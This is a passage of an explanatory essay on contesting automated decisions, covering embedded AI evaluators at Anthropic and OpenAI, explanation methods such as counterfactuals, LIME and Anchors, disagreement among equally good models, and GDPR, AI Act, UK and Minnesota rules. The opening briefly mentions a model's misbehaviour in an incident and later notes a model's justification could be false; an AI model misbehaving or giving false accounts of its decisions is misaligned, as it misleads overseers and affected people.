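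The agreement covered seven questions, none of them about how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone can reveal.

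In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which cites an open letter from evaluators opposing such ties.

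Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

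Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish. CNA also cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

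All of these arrangements are voluntary, and they concern the risks of a model or a company. None of them gives the loan applicant anyone to appeal to. METR apparently couldn't examine her case even if she asked, because customer data is off limits.

### Why an explanation may not be enough to overturn a decision

To contest a particular decision, a person needs information that would let her show it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common ways of explaining a model's decision and find that each can reveal an error in a similar case without showing that the disputed decision is wrong.

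A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case with a different result. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 but would approve the same application at $40,100. She may reasonably think that two applicants this similar deserve the same decision. If they do, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

The second method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's results for cases similar to the applicant's, to estimate whether each feature raises or lowers the chance of approval. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan raises that chance, which seems backwards. If the formula fits well enough, some of the model's estimates for similar cases must be wrong. Its estimate for the applicant may still be right, or wrong by too little to matter.

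The third, Anchors, looks for a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. Suppose the bank's model refuses 95% of nearby applicants who have been in their job for under two years, but everyone agrees that applicants whose savings exceed the loan should be approved. If more than 5% of all nearby applicants meet both conditions, the model must refuse at least one person it should approve, though again not necessarily the person complaining.

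All three results assume that the person's intuition about the case is correct. When it isn't, the conflict shows nothing about the decision.

### Evidence that bears on the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the record. If the bank has the wrong income for an applicant, and its model would approve her with the correct figure, the bank can't defend the refusal without questioning the model it relies on. To find such mistakes, people need to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

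A person can also supply relevant facts that the system never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce her essay's drafts and version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal prediction, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the school probably has no model that can weigh an essay's version history, so a person has to judge it, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

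The last kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. The bank could train several in the same way and calculate

minimum chance of error = the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Suppose 13 of 20 models refuse the applicant and 7 approve her. If she deserves approval, 13 are wrong, and if she doesn't, 7 are. A model picked at random from the set therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

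Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can warrant a reversal. A 35% chance of error surely justifies a review, but most of the models still refuse her, so it's hard to see why that chance alone should justify a reversal.

With a language model, the bank could run the same application 20 times, which takes much less computation than training 20 models. A split result would show that chance had affected the decision. Repeating the application would not reveal errors that the model makes every time.

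### Choosing one's own questions

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the right decision. Huang and Grote treat contesting as adversarial, because an organisation may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes. If the organisation chooses which explanation to give, it can choose one that doesn't reveal them.

A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals. For example, an applicant might have got an interview if he had had another year of experience, and also if he had been white. The first counterfactual offers him only recourse, while the second gives him grounds to contest the refusal. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second even if the first involves a smaller change, because nobody has a neutral way to measure how similar two applicants are.

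Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A woman who isn't white might still be denied an interview if only her race or only her gender were different, but get one if she were a white man with the same record. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, there are 7 combinations to test with 3 characteristics and 1,023 with 10.

Even the right counterfactual may be useful only with outside knowledge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs partly because of his results on personality tests. Knowing that a better score would have got him an interview was not enough. He also had to connect the score to his bipolar disorder and show, using reports from earlier jobs, that the condition didn't affect his work. Another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

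In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. An explanation of the prediction helps him only if he knows he has the disorder and sees why it matters.

Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to reveal simple data errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, showing her the record would always alert her to the error, while a counterfactual explanation might do so only if it happened to mention the ratio.

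Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the system several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers also cost money, and people who understand a system well can learn to game it.

A limit on questions would be more restrictive with a language model, because its answers can vary from run to run. Testing three suspicions, each with an altered application run 20 times, and running the original application 20 times takes 80 queries. The organisation would do better to count each altered application as one question and run the repeats itself.

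### What the law requires

The rights below apply mainly against the organisation that makes or uses the decision. Disagreeing with a chatbot's answer to a trivia question isn't enough to invoke them.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Information | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Made by automated means alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | The person's data and meaningful information about the logic involved | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a right to contest |
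| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None under this article |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
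| Minnesota: Consumer Data Privacy Act | Those that rest on automated profiling, with legal or similarly significant effects | The reason for the result and the data used | Correction of inaccurate data and a re-evaluation |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits important decisions made by automated means alone. It allows them when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when legislation permits them with its own safeguards. The review rights in the table apply to the first two exceptions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily.

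The court considered what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

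The court also suggested that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which both research groups consider weak grounds for overturning a decision. The court ruled on what the customer was entitled to learn but did not decide whether the refusal was correct.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision with help from an AI system. It covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, where the affected person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Since Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, it may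 have little practical effect before then.

The UK law replaced the country's own version of Article 22. Under its test of meaningful human involvement, a decision shouldn't fall outside the rules just because an employee approves whatever a model recommends.

Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, covers both recourse and contesting. People can ask why profiling led to a decision and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different one. They can also review the data and, if the decision relied on inaccurate data, have it corrected and the decision reevaluated. The law has exemptions, including one for banks, so the loan applicant probably couldn't use it.

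### Does any of these rules require a genuine revision?

None of the four rules requires an organisation to prove that its explanation is faithful. The EU court's phrase "actually applied" comes closest, because an explanation that misdescribes the procedure wouldn't meet that standard. But the judgment doesn't set out a test for this, and the customer seldom has the access to run one. A bank could send an applicant its model's own justification for a refusal, which might be false even if it is concise and intelligible.

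Human review doesn't guarantee recomputation either. Suppose a bank has recorded an applicant's debt-to-income ratio as 45% when it is 30%. A reviewer could correct the figure and reassess the application, or could find the model's original explanation convincing and write a new letter citing the applicant's short employment history. In both cases a person has intervened and the applicant has given her view.

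Minnesota's law is the most specific here because it would require the company to reevaluate the case using the 30% figure. The new evaluation could still lead to a justified refusal. To show that it had taken the correction into account, the company could disclose the result for each figure, with all other inputs unchanged. The law doesn't explicitly require that comparison.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to more than standard explanations. They point out that Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting new evidence. A recital, part of the law's introductory text, also calls for organisations to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. On this reading, an applicant could demand to try other inputs and to learn whether equally good models give different results for her. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't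 require this much, so a bank that refused would have an arguable case.
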